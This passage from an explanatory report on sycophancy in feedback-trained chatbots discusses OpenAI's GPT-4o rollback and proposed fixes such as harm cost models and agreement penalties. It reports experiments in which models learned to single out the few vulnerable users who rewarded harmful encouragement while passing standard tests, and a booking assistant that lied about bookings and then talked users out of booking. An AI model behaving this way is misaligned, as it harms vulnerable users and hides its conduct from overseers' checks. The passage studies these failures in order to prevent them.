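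In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Averages can hide harm to so few users, and a random check of 45 conversations would have a 40% chance of including none of them. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

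The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit feedback that rewards bad advice, even when such feedback is rare. It can't show how common this feedback is among real people, because the researchers instructed some simulated users to give it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some updates. In its first account, it had said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback.

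The expert checks and sycophancy tests provide evidence other than user approval, which the April process lacked. Long-term satisfaction is a less reassuring measure. Users of the April version came back more often, so a measure based on return visits would have favoured it, and people who have adopted a false belief may stay satisfied for a long time.

The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

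### What a separate harm signal would need

A separate cost model, like those in the section on limits on harm, could in principle have given the flattering answers in the earlier example a cost of 0.30, but only if it covered this kind of harm. OpenAI already rewarded correctness and safety as well as approval, and Meta had a dedicated safety model, but neither OpenAI's safety evaluations nor Meta's model was designed for a well-meaning user with a bad business plan. The evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and Meta trained its model on prompts with harmful intent.

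Someone other than the approving user, or the same user at a later date, would also have to supply the labels. The labeller would often have to judge a whole conversation, because Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs got worse as they went on. Severe cases made up 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, so finding 100 of them would require a random sample of about 130,000. General labels for honesty and harmlessness may not be enough. A preference model trained for both still sometimes preferred the more disempowering response in a test with 360 prompts.

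The signal must also keep its influence when developers add other rewards. In a weighted sum, a new approval reward can outweigh a harm penalty that was large enough before. Setting a limit on harm and adjusting the penalty's weight to enforce it, as Safe RLHF does, avoids this.

Finally, training can lead the policy to harmful behaviour that the signal misses. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Mixing in existing safety data, including data from the Safe RLHF project, improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when this data made up 75% of the training data.

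### Allowing for biased votes

Developers could instead widen the uncertainty set to allow for approval overstating an answer's value by up to b. But this would lower every answer's bound by the same b, so the ranking wouldn't change. With a million ratings of each style, the bound for flattery would still be 0.08 higher.

The allowance has to be larger for flattering answers than for candid ones. In the example, a difference of more than 0.08 would change the choice, and b would have to be at least 0.30 for the range to include the true value of flattery. Thumbs ratings contain no information about either number. Developers could estimate the bias from votes on questions with known answers, as B does, but would have to assume that the bias is similar for questions about relationships or business plans.

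Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreement wins 60% of votes, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the reward's bias towards agreement. The penalty keeps the policy from agreeing more often than the starting model does, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had.

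The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express through tone or selective emphasis. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty also requires a way to tell which beliefs are false. Suppose 10% of users' claims are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims but also 10% of the true ones. Half of the flagged claims are then true, and for those the penalty trains the model to contradict users who are right.
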